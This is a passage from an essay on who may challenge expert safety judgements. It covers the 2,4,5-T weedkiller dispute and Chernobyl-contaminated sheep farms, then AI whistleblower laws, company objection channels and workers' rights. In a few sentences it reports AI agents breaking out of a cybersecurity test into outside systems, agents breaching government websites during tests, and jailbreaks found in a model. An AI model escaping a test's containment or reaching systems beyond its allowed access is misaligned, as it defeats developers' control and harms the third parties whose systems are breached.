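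But King's argument depends on someone finding out how people were using the chemical. In March 1981, after two reviews, the government didn't know how many people handled 2,4,5-T. A government medical service had not yet decided whether a planned series of urine tests on those workers was worth doing, according to Hansard (1981). The American researchers had already used urine samples to estimate how much of the chemical volunteers absorbed through the skin. Similar tests on British farms could have shown whether the problems with equipment and clothing that the union complained about led to dangerous doses, and the results could have gone against either side.

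Opposition MPs also proposed changing who sat on the committee. One wanted members from the farming industry and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Another wanted trade unionists and other representatives of the public, as on the government's committee for genetic manipulation. Wiggin replied that he could not conceive that such people would be "any better qualified" than the scientists. He was right about toxicology, but a sprayer would have been the best-qualified member on questions about gloves, hoses and the weather.

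### The boycott

The union's members could act without waiting for the committee to change its mind. By March 1980, according to the Labour MP Roy Mason, trade unions, workers and local authorities had already banned the weedkiller. Sheffield's council had banned it by July, and King knew of one or two councils that had temporarily stopped using it. The agriculture ministry had no reliable list, but Wiggin confirmed that some councils had stopped their own employees from using it (Hansard (1980)). In March 1981 another MP, Roger Thomas, told the House that major unions were refusing to let their members handle it and that more and more councils were giving it up.

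This was the union side's clearest success, and it came without a finding that the chemical was harmful or that the committee had made a mistake. A council deciding what to spray on its verges can ask whether it needs this weedkiller when others would do, which is an easier question than whether 2,4,5-T causes miscarriages. Refusing to handle a product also takes no expert's permission, though it does take organised workers, and a farmer who did his own spraying could carry on. (Employees' present legal rights to refuse unsafe AI systems belong to a later section.)

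The boycott also made the scientific dispute harder to settle. Thomas asked whether enough people still handled 2,4,5-T for a study of its health effects, but the government couldn't tell him.

### Why the United States acted sooner

In March 1979, the month of the British committee's first review, the EPA suspended the use of 2,4,5-T in forests, on pastures and along rights of way such as power lines. Those uses made up about 74% of the 9.3 million pounds Americans used each year. Wiggin told Parliament a year later that the chemical was not banned in the United States, but this was true only in that the EPA still allowed it on rice, rangeland and a few other sites.

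The immediate cause was a complaint much like the British union's. Eight women who lived near Alsea, Oregon, reported 13 miscarriages between 1972 and 1977, all within weeks of the spring spraying of nearby forests. The British dossier had no comparison group, but the EPA compared the area's miscarriage rate with the rates in a city and in a rural area where people used little or no 2,4,5-T. The rate near Alsea was significantly higher, and it rose in June and July, about two months after spraying.

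The Alsea study was still weak evidence because it had not measured the women's exposure to the chemical, and industry scientists soon attacked it for that. When the EPA set out its case against the remaining uses in December 1979, it no longer mentioned Alsea and relied on animal tests and estimates of exposure. The agency had gone back to Oregon to test tissue samples for dioxin, but six years later campaigners were still suing to get the results.

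American and British scientists largely agreed. The EPA's scientific panel saw no "immediate or substantial hazard" in the remaining uses of 2,4,5-T and thought hearings on them premature, but the agency went ahead with them anyway. In 1971 it had also overruled an advisory committee that wanted to keep 2,4,5-T on the market with a limit on its dioxin content. British ministers were also free to disagree with their advisers, but they accepted the committee's conclusions as sufficient reason not to act.

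The two governments also treated doubts about a pesticide's safety differently. A US appeals court had ruled in 1973 that a manufacturer must keep proving that its pesticide should be on the market, and that the EPA has a duty to start cancelling it if there is substantial doubt about its safety. In Britain, the MP John Home Robertson asked why ministers assumed that a chemical was safe until someone else could prove it dangerous. Wiggin pointed to the strict tests that chemicals undergo. But Walker had refused an inquiry because he had no new evidence, so in practice the union had to provide it.

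The most important difference for the farm workers' argument was that the EPA hearings had to decide whether 2,4,5-T caused unreasonable harm "when used in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". If workers commonly sprayed without gloves, the agency had to consider what happened to them. A British minister, by contrast, could say that the product was safe when used as recommended, without knowing how often people followed the recommendations.

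American law did not guarantee caution, however. In 1974 the EPA had abandoned an attempt to stop the use of 2,4,5-T on rice because its researchers couldn't reliably measure whether dioxin was building up in people and food. Wagner attributes much of the agency's later boldness to politics. Oregon residents were suing over spraying, Vietnam veterans were suing over Agent Orange, and the weedkiller had become less important in the market because researchers had found equally effective substitutes.

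The EPA never had to finish proving its case either. Its hearings began in March 1980, and within a year over 100 witnesses had testified and the transcript had reached 23,000 pages, but there was no decision. Dow gave up in October 1983, after spending about $10 million on its defence. It still maintained that 2,4,5-T was safe, but said the agency was ignoring the science and the product was no longer worth the expense. The last American registrations ended in February 1985, after other companies failed to pursue their own challenges.

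### Later evidence

Later research supported the worry about cancer more than the one about miscarriage. In 1994 the US Institute of Medicine reviewed studies of veterans and of workers exposed to herbicides or dioxin, and found sufficient evidence of an association with soft-tissue sarcoma, the cancer that Swedish researchers had reported in people who handled 2,4,5-T. British MPs had raised those Swedish cases in March 1980, and Wiggin had replied that the committee was examining them but that not all the facts were available. In 1997 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified TCDD, the contaminant, as carcinogenic to humans, although some epidemiologists still disputed the human evidence.

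The Institute of Medicine found too little evidence on miscarriage to decide either way. The committee was therefore justified in refusing to treat the union's cases as proof, but it was not similarly justified in assuming that farm workers could follow the instructions.

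## Whose knowledge should count

The farm workers knew things about spraying that the pesticides committee didn't, which is one argument for hearing challengers who have no scientific credentials. Two other arguments apply even to people with no special knowledge. One is that deciding how much evidence is enough involves a value judgement, and the other is that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it.

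### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Brian Wynne, the sociologist who analysed the 2,4,5-T dispute, is better known for his research on sheep farmers. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) retells it. On 2 May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on northern England and Wales. Four days later the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that there was no risk to health in Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, so new grass would be clean and levels in the sheep would fall. But the levels stayed the same or rose, and the last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

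The forecast relied on tests of alkaline clay soils, but the Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soil and a lot of rain, and in those conditions caesium keeps circulating. The scientists fenced in sheep for their experiments, ignoring the farmers' warning that this would ruin the results because the animals were used to roaming. One farmer complained that the scientists thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". They also recommended moving sheep to less contaminated land further down, which wasn't practical.

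The argument from this case is that any forecast about a hazard depends on facts about the place and what people and animals do there. People who work there know some of these facts, and visiting specialists often don't. A forecast that leaves out such facts can fail even if its physics is correct, so forecasters should ask the people who work there.

The premise that local people know the facts that matter needs the most care. The farmers warned that the three-week plan didn't account for the soil on the fells, but explaining what peat does to caesium required soil science. The government's physicists needed to consult a soil chemist as well as the farmers.

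### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, even when they are only doing science:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement.

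Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a product is harmful. Allowing a harmful product would cause a loss *L*, and banning a harmless one would cause a loss *B*. A ban has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should ban the product when *p* is above 50%. If allowing a harmful product is nine times as bad as banning a harmless one, the threshold falls to 10%. Two regulators who agree that the probability is 20% could therefore make opposite decisions if they weigh the two mistakes differently, without disagreeing about any scientific fact.

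Rudner argued that even if scientists only report the 20% and let ministers decide, they are still accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. The philosopher Heather Douglas added in 2000 that researchers face similar choices earlier, when they choose methods and interpret ambiguous data. By statistical convention, for example, researchers usually accept no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect that is really a fluke, but commonly accept a 20% chance of missing a real one, according to van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*. This makes sense for a scientific journal that wants to keep false claims out, but it could lead a regulator to miss a cancer risk.

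Rudner and Douglas show that no report is free of value judgements, but some reports leave more of those judgements to the minister. If she is told that there is a 20% chance of harm, on stated assumptions, she can decide for herself whether that risk is acceptable, whereas scientists who call a system "safe" have already decided that for her. Rudner and Douglas's argument means that scientists have no exclusive claim to this decision, but it doesn't establish who should make it.

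### The people who bear the risk

Approving a product or releasing a model exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. Experts may know how large the risk is, but that doesn't give them the right to accept it for others. If people should have some say in decisions that could seriously injure them, those exposed to the risk have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing about the science.

Waldman pairs the sheep farmers with the 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat. On 1 March 1954 the boat was outside the announced danger zone when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was twice as powerful as the scientists had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on the crew. One of them died that September. Waldman draws the same lessons about narrow expertise from both cases, but the cases support different arguments. The farmers had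 a claim to a say because they could have corrected the scientists' experiments. The fishermen's claim comes from the danger they were in, since they couldn't have corrected the estimate of the bomb's power.

Giving people a say can't mean giving everyone a veto, because almost any decision puts somebody at risk, and banning a useful product can hurt people too. Elected governments are supposed to balance these interests, but a government that hears only that a product is safe may not realise that its advisers have already done some of the balancing.

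### Experts without certificates

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) made the best-known argument for limiting who takes part in technical decisions. They agreed with Wynne that certified scientists are not the only experts, but objected that sociologists had argued for wider participation without saying where it should stop.

"The Third Wave of Science Studies" (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from the fact that politicians often have to act before scientists agree, so someone must decide whose technical opinion counts. It argues that expertise is a real ability that people gain through experience in a specialist field, with or without a certificate, and that only people with that ability should contribute to the technical side of a decision. Everyone else has a citizen's rights on the political side. The same rule applies to scientists outside their field,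 so a physicist who knows nothing about sheep has no more technical authority on questions about sheep than a shopkeeper does.

Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. Collins and Evans give the example of lying in bed, which people do for years without becoming experts at it, because anybody can do it without practice. They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's knowledge, from interactional expertise, which is enough to have a useful conversation with its practitioners. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers, but seemed reluctant to acquire or use it. Collins and Evans suggest that a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, might have put the farmers' case in terms the scientists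 would have found harder to resist.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, responded in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), as did Wynne in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). Collins and Evans replied in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). Wynne returned to the dispute in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He accepts that scientists know more than the public about technical questions in their own fields, but thinks Collins and Evans treat public disputes as arguments about who knows the answer, when people are often objecting to the question. He thinks every citizen is in principle qualified to help decide what the issue is, though not to settle the specialist questions that follow.

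Both sides therefore agree that the farmers knew important things the scientists didn't, and that the scientists should have learned from them. Their disagreement is clearer in the case of Sellafield, a nuclear plant near the farms. Many farmers believed it had caused some of the contamination that the government blamed on Chernobyl. Collins and Evans accept that the farmers had learned, over years of dealing with Sellafield, how far to trust its statements. But they would give a Cumbrian with no sheep and no such experience only a citizen's political rights, whereas Wynne would give her as much right as a farmer to ask why nobody was investigating the plant.

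Collins and Evans have the stronger argument once someone has chosen the question. Whether caesium came from Chernobyl or Sellafield has to be settled by measurement, not by a vote. But someone has to decide to take the measurement. Collins and Evans would leave such choices to politics, and Wynne replies that scientists and officials often make them first and then present the result as pure science. When that happens, the political process has no say in the choice.

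### Companies as challengers

A serious objection to open challenge is that companies will exploit it. The tobacco industry delayed regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, without having to prove that smoking was safe. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recalls this strategy and its later use over climate change, and warns that it is already being used in debates about technology. If anyone can dispute a finding, the best-funded challengers will often be companies disputing evidence against their own products.

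Collins and Evans's test wouldn't keep these companies out, because they employ real toxicologists. The burden of proof matters more, because doubt helps the manufacturer if a regulator has to prove harm but counts against the manufacturer if it has to prove safety.

Governments can also weaken public protection by challenging experts. The same essay describes a recent memo in which the deputy administrator of the EPA told staff to stop using a programme that had assessed the dangers of individual chemicals for nearly 40 years. The agency's policy offices would do the assessments instead. In a case like this, separating technical from political questions, as Collins and Evans do, would protect the public.

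But excluding outsiders doesn't guarantee that experts will treat the evidence evenly. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues compared how regulators treated studies that reported harm with how they treated studies that reported none. They looked at four cases, which were a group of fungicides, a genetically modified maize, the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate. The last two had enough studies to make a count possible.

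| Review | Studies reporting no harm that reviewers discounted | Studies reporting harm that reviewers discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, European Food Safety Authority (critics' count) | 19 of 81 | 73 of 73 |
| Same review (count by the authority's staff) | 27 of 78 | 16 of 37 |
| Glyphosate and genetic damage, German risk assessment institute | 3 of 60 | 48 of 49 |
| Glyphosate and genetic damage, EPA | 0 of 44 | 19 of 21 |

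The two aspartame counts nearly agree on the reassuring studies and differ mainly on how many studies indicated harm, 73 or 37. By the staff's figures, reviewers rejected 35% of the reassuring studies and 43% of the worrying ones, a small gap. The critics, who included Millstone, published their classification of every study, while the authority's staff gave only totals, so outsiders can check only the critics' count.

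Counts like these can't prove unfairness, because the studies that reported harm might have been worse. Manufacturers had commissioned most of the reassuring glyphosate studies, while nearly all the worrying ones came from scientific journals. Journal studies might be less likely to meet a regulator's standards. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues reply that the German institute accepted all 16 journal studies that found no genetic damage and rejected all 48 that found some. This makes it less likely that the institute rejected studies only for their quality, but doesn't rule it out.

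Reviewers' comments on particular studies are better evidence. The Advisory Committee on Pesticides, which had defended 2,4,5-T, reviewed the fungicides in the late 1980s. In one experiment, 88% of male mice and all the females developed liver tumours after receiving a chemical that the fungicides break down into, compared with 21% of males and no females among untreated mice. The committee said the increase was unlikely to be due to the chemical, because such tumours are common in mice. Yet it accepted without comment a reassuring study of one of the fungicides, zineb, that had only ten rats in each group. Even if zineb had raised the tumour rate from 10% to 60%, that study had a 34% chance of missing the effect.

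The dispute over maize that makes a pest-killing toxin was similar. Swiss-led experiments found that the toxin also killed the larvae of lacewings, insects that eat pests. British, European and American reviewers discounted the result, partly because laboratory conditions were unrealistic. But they had accepted reassuring laboratory tests, including some that put the toxin on the outside of moth eggs. Lacewing larvae pierce the eggs and suck out the contents, so they may never have swallowed the toxin. The EPA's scientific advisory panel said the agency had given the worrying research "an excessively critical analysis".

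Van Zwanenberg and colleagues chose these cases partly because they already knew them, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't show that any of the four products is harmful. Its explanations for the problem are tentative. One is that overworked officials rely on what companies send them. The German institute copied an entire section of its glyphosate review from the manufacturer, Monsanto, without saying so. Another is a wish to avoid restricting harmless products. In 2006 a member of Britain's Committee on Toxicity said its members had "a particular responsibility to seek and to avoid false positives".

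Some unequal treatment of evidence is legitimate. Regulators may restrict a drug after one good study of its side effects, but require several large trials before approving it. This is a value judgement of Rudner's kind, and van Zwanenberg and colleagues accept it if the regulator makes it openly. They object to treating a flaw as fatal in one study and harmless in another, because no view about how harmful a mistake would be can justify that. An outsider can look for such inconsistencies without a laboratory if she can read the studies and the regulator's reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Requiring consistency also guards against manufactured doubt, because a company that criticises a study for using too few animals must accept the same criticism of its own studies.

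### Weapons and chatbots

Waldman asks whether knowing how to code, or having a computer science degree, should give someone priority in making AI policy. He thinks such knowledge covers only part of the problem, and wants policymakers to hear from labour organisers, community advocates and auditors too. But he doesn't think just anyone should set the danger zone for a nuclear test. How much a challenger without credentials can contribute depends on the harm.

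Collins and Evans's test works well when the dispute is over whether a model helps people build a biological weapon. Outsiders usually can't test the model without its safeguards, and publishing a convincing demonstration might help an attacker. Most people also couldn't tell whether the model's instructions would work. The argument from practical knowledge therefore applies only to a small group, such as laboratory technicians who know where experiments go wrong, whether or not they have doctorates.

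The value-judgement argument has much wider reach. Suppose wrongly releasing the model would be 999 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. By the formula above, the developer should hold it back if the chance of disaster exceeds one in 1,000. No virology test can show whether 999 is the right number, and the people who might die in an attack have a strong claim to help choose it.

When a chatbot may be harming its users, the public also has evidence to offer. A user knows what she asked, what the chatbot answered, how many hours she spent with it and what she did afterwards. A tester who writes staged conversations has to guess at all of this, much as the pesticides committee guessed at how people sprayed. Most users still aren't experts by Collins and Evans's standard, since almost anyone can talk to a chatbot, but evaluators need them as witnesses.

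Wynne's point about who chooses the question also matters more here. A parent who thinks a companion chatbot is making her son ill may accept OpenAI's scores in the three areas its Preparedness Framework covers, but object that none of them is the harm she is worried about. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that experts lose public trust when they dismiss harms that people see in their own lives, and gives AI companions aimed at children as an example. It adds that public outrage can draw attention away from harms with better evidence.

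A user's own experience can't establish that the chatbot caused her illness, just as the union's cases couldn't establish that 2,4,5-T caused miscarriages. She might have turned to the chatbot because she was already unhappy. Researchers would need a comparison group here too, and the developer holds most of the usage records. Other harms are hard for the people affected to notice. The same essay describes hiring software that consistently ranks some candidates lower than others. A rejected candidate sees only her own rejection and would need the employer's records to see the pattern.

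## How employees and workers object to a safety judgement

A developer's own staff often have evidence that outsiders lack, but the developer can punish them more easily than any other challenger, because it pays their salaries and may control shares worth far more than those salaries. People who have to use an AI system at work, like the farm workers who sprayed 2,4,5-T, know what happens in practice but rarely see the tests. The law mostly protects developers' staff when they pass on information, while some European countries require employers to consult workers before introducing AI that they will have to use.

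### Objecting inside the company

An OpenAI employee who thinks a model is unsafe would normally argue the point with her colleagues first. If that fails, she can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous hotline, under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued in January. The policy also covers contractors and bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

The company handles an employee's objection differently depending on whether she alleges misconduct or raises a safety concern. Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's safety policies. In those cases, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and determines whether someone broke a rule, and the company normally sends the employee an update within 30 days. If she raises a safety concern, Compliance talks to experts and checks whether the right people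 made the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they did, or it may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

That should work well for an employee who has seen something the decision makers haven't, such as a failed test that nobody passed on. It helps much less if they have seen all the evidence and she thinks they weighed it badly. The policy gives no one the job of overruling virologists on virology, and nobody would want compliance officers to do it. She has no right to take her objection to the board committee herself, and the policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

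Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has also published a policy on such violations. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies, points out that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, since unpublished policies cover other misconduct. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An employee who thought this reckless could have said so in the forum, but the anonymous channel would not have covered her complaint, because the company had changed its rule rather than broken it.

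A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them, and American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss people at will. AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure can't establish this, because if nine out of ten whistleblowers go to their employer first, they would make up about nine out of ten retaliation cases even if internal reports were no riskier than others.

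### Telling the authorities

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives some of these employees rights they can enforce in court. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law protects staff who report problems, and it also imposes publication and reporting duties on developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who can use this protection and for what.

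Any employee can report a violation of the law. Under SB 53, violations now include a large developer making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or not following its own published safety framework. Only "covered employees" can report a danger when nobody has broken the law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might mean everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses.

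The danger itself has to be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

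- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a risk of significant harm to even one person.

These conditions exclude some of the disputes that an evaluation is most likely to cause. An employee might have feared that criminals would use the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol to attack hospitals. Such an attack would not have counted as a catastrophic risk, however many patients might die, because a human would be directing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This kind of harm can qualify, but someone who had foreseen it would also have needed reason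 to expect a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 casualties.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but journalists are not on the list. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the developer must update the whistleblower every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused in the report. This improves on OpenAI's policy, under which Compliance decides whether a concern goes to the board, but it applies only to catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53.

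An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court to stop it. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The developer may also have to pay her legal fees if she wins. The official penalty is weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold above which SB 53 counts it as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

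*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case that shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the allegation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped her, because a product can be bad for children without putting more than 50 people at risk in a single incident.

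Whistleblower protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI found no clear mandate for California's attorney general to intervene when a developer hasn't broken the law. A covered employee could therefore lawfully report a dangerous model to an official who has no clear power to act.

### Europe and Congress

The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. They can report directly to a public authority. They can also go public if an authority or the company has failed to act in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if they have reason to fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.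 OpenAI's policy repeats these conditions in an appendix for its European staff.

The directive can protect an employee who objects to a safety assessment, even though it is written for reports of breaches and so looks narrower than SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a bad enough assessment may itself breach the Act. An employee who thinks the evidence is too thin can present her objection as a report of that breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. Regulators and courts would have to decide how bad an assessment must be to count.

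The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of casualties. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put nearly identical protections, explicitly including contractors, into an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members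 take their seats in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal, also contained whistleblower protections. Its authors have since split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that the package would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. Whether California's employees would gain or lose depends on which whistleblower provisions survive.

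### A disagreement that breaks no law

All these laws suit an employee who can point to a violation or a danger, but many objections to a safety evaluation allege neither. Suppose an OpenAI researcher thought the company had too little evidence to rate GPT-5.6 Sol below High for self-improvement. She would be claiming that nobody had shown Sol was safe enough for that rating, not that it was dangerous. If the company had followed its framework honestly, she would have nothing to report under SB 53, and Grassley's bill wouldn't obviously help her either.

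Employees and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, can file a "differing professional opinion", a written objection to a technical or policy position the agency has already adopted. Objections to drafts go through a separate procedure. A panel of three people who weren't involved in the decision reviews a differing professional opinion, and the objector proposes candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to the head of the office concerned, who decides. The objector can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some offices, to the commissioners. After the case closes, the objector can ask the NRC to publish the file, with sensitive information removed.

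Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The panel disagreed, and the agency turned down his appeal in 2014, but his argument and the agency's answer are public. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected in the early 1990s to rules that let plants keep running with cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001 a group drawn from the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety declined to recommend abandoning the rules, but found that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research.

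Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Hopenfeld's is hard to classify because he was partly right about the science but didn't get the action he wanted. Both men did get a written answer on the technical question from people who hadn't made the original decision, which OpenAI's policy doesn't promise. But ten years is a long time to wait for an answer when a developer may replace a model within months.

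AI developers could copy the procedure, but it would probably work less well for them. NRC staff judge plants that the NRC doesn't own, whereas a panel at OpenAI would judge OpenAI's own product, and its members might own shares that would lose value if the release were delayed. Adding an outsider to the panel would reduce this problem.

### Letters and resignations

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Vox reported on these agreements in May, and within weeks OpenAI began removing the harshest terms. The effect of the press coverage is unusually clear in this case because the company withdrew the same terms that the coverage had exposed.

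On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* (Tom's Guide) reports that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against critics and to let employees raise concerns anonymously.

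Some changes that people might credit to the letter began before it. OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline in April, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the company was already softening its exit agreements when the letter came out. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the letter, in October. But in July, whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's contracts discouraged staff from talking to the authorities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* recounts. The letter, the complaint and months of bad publicity may all have contributed to the new policy.

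The letter's influence on legislation is more plausible. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect warnings about dangers that aren't illegal, which the 13 signatories had identified as a gap in existing protections. Sayidali and colleagues still use the letter to argue for federal protection. This is good evidence that the letter helped shape the debate, though legislators could also have drawn on the similar protections that federal government employees have long had.

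The causes of the events of 2026 are harder to establish. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI threatened human existence, and the resignation went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. The essay's title suggests that Amodei knew of the July letter, but not that the letter changed his mind.

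*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) sets out the September events in order and also contains a rival explanation to staff pressure. That month, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Such breaches give a company a strong reason to stop training whether or not anyone resigns. OpenAI had also paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, before the resignation. To show that staff pressure made the difference, one would need evidence of how the decision was made, such as board minutes, or a concession that only the staff had asked for.

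### Workers who have to use AI

Employees who don't build AI may still have to work beside it or follow its instructions. EU law has long protected workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. In France, a worker needs only reasonable grounds to think her own life or health is in such danger, and no expert has to agree with her first. This protection would help a warehouse worker whose robot swings at people. It would do little for a nurse who thinks a triage tool is endangering her patients, because she isn't the one in danger, or for an employee whom a monitoring system is slowly wearing down.

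Most other objections go through elected representatives. In Germany, staff can elect a works council, which has a legal right to information about plans to use AI. The council can also call in an expert at the employer's cost. Before 2021 it had to show that it needed one, and employers could dispute this. Since then, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee. The expert can read a supplier's test results and tell the council what the supplier didn't test, but she can't veto anything. The farm workers' union had no such help when it faced a committee of toxicologists.

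German works councils also share in some decisions. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, and to settle how the company will meet its general legal duties on health protection at work. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. A council can therefore use this process to dispute whether an AI system is safe for the people who work with it. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so couldn't use the tool to monitor them. A works council also has no power over whether an AI system is safe for customers.

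French staff committees have weaker rights over the decision but have used them to get AI tools suspended. An employer must consult the committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools that a company was piloting while still consulting its committee. The company argued that the pilot was only an experiment, but the judge found that staff were already using the tools, so the company had begun to introduce them. The suspension was to last until the consultation was over. A court in Créteil made a similar order that July.

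Neither court decided whether the tools were safe. Once the committee has given its opinion, the employer can go ahead, even if the opinion is hostile. If the committee says nothing within the time limit, usually two months when it has appointed an expert, the law treats its silence as a hostile opinion. An employer that consults properly from the start therefore faces a short delay at most. The committee mainly gains the expert's report, which is mostly paid for by the employer. If the expert finds a real hazard, an employer that ignores it will have trouble claiming later that it didn't know.

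The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, deals with safety more directly. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services. These companies must assess whether their automated systems create risks of accidents, stress or physical strain, and must not use them in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. A courier whose app sets delivery times she can meet only by jumping red lights can therefore object to the times themselves, without having to find fault with how the company introduced them. Her representatives can choose an expert to help them, and if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's fee, provided the fee is proportionate.

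The directive also gives individuals a way to challenge decisions. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and anyone who asks for a review of such a decision must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. The self-employed have this right too, but the health and safety rules protect only people in an employment relationship. A courier may therefore have to prove that she is an employee before she can argue that the app is dangerous. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

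## How outside assessors get access and publish disagreement

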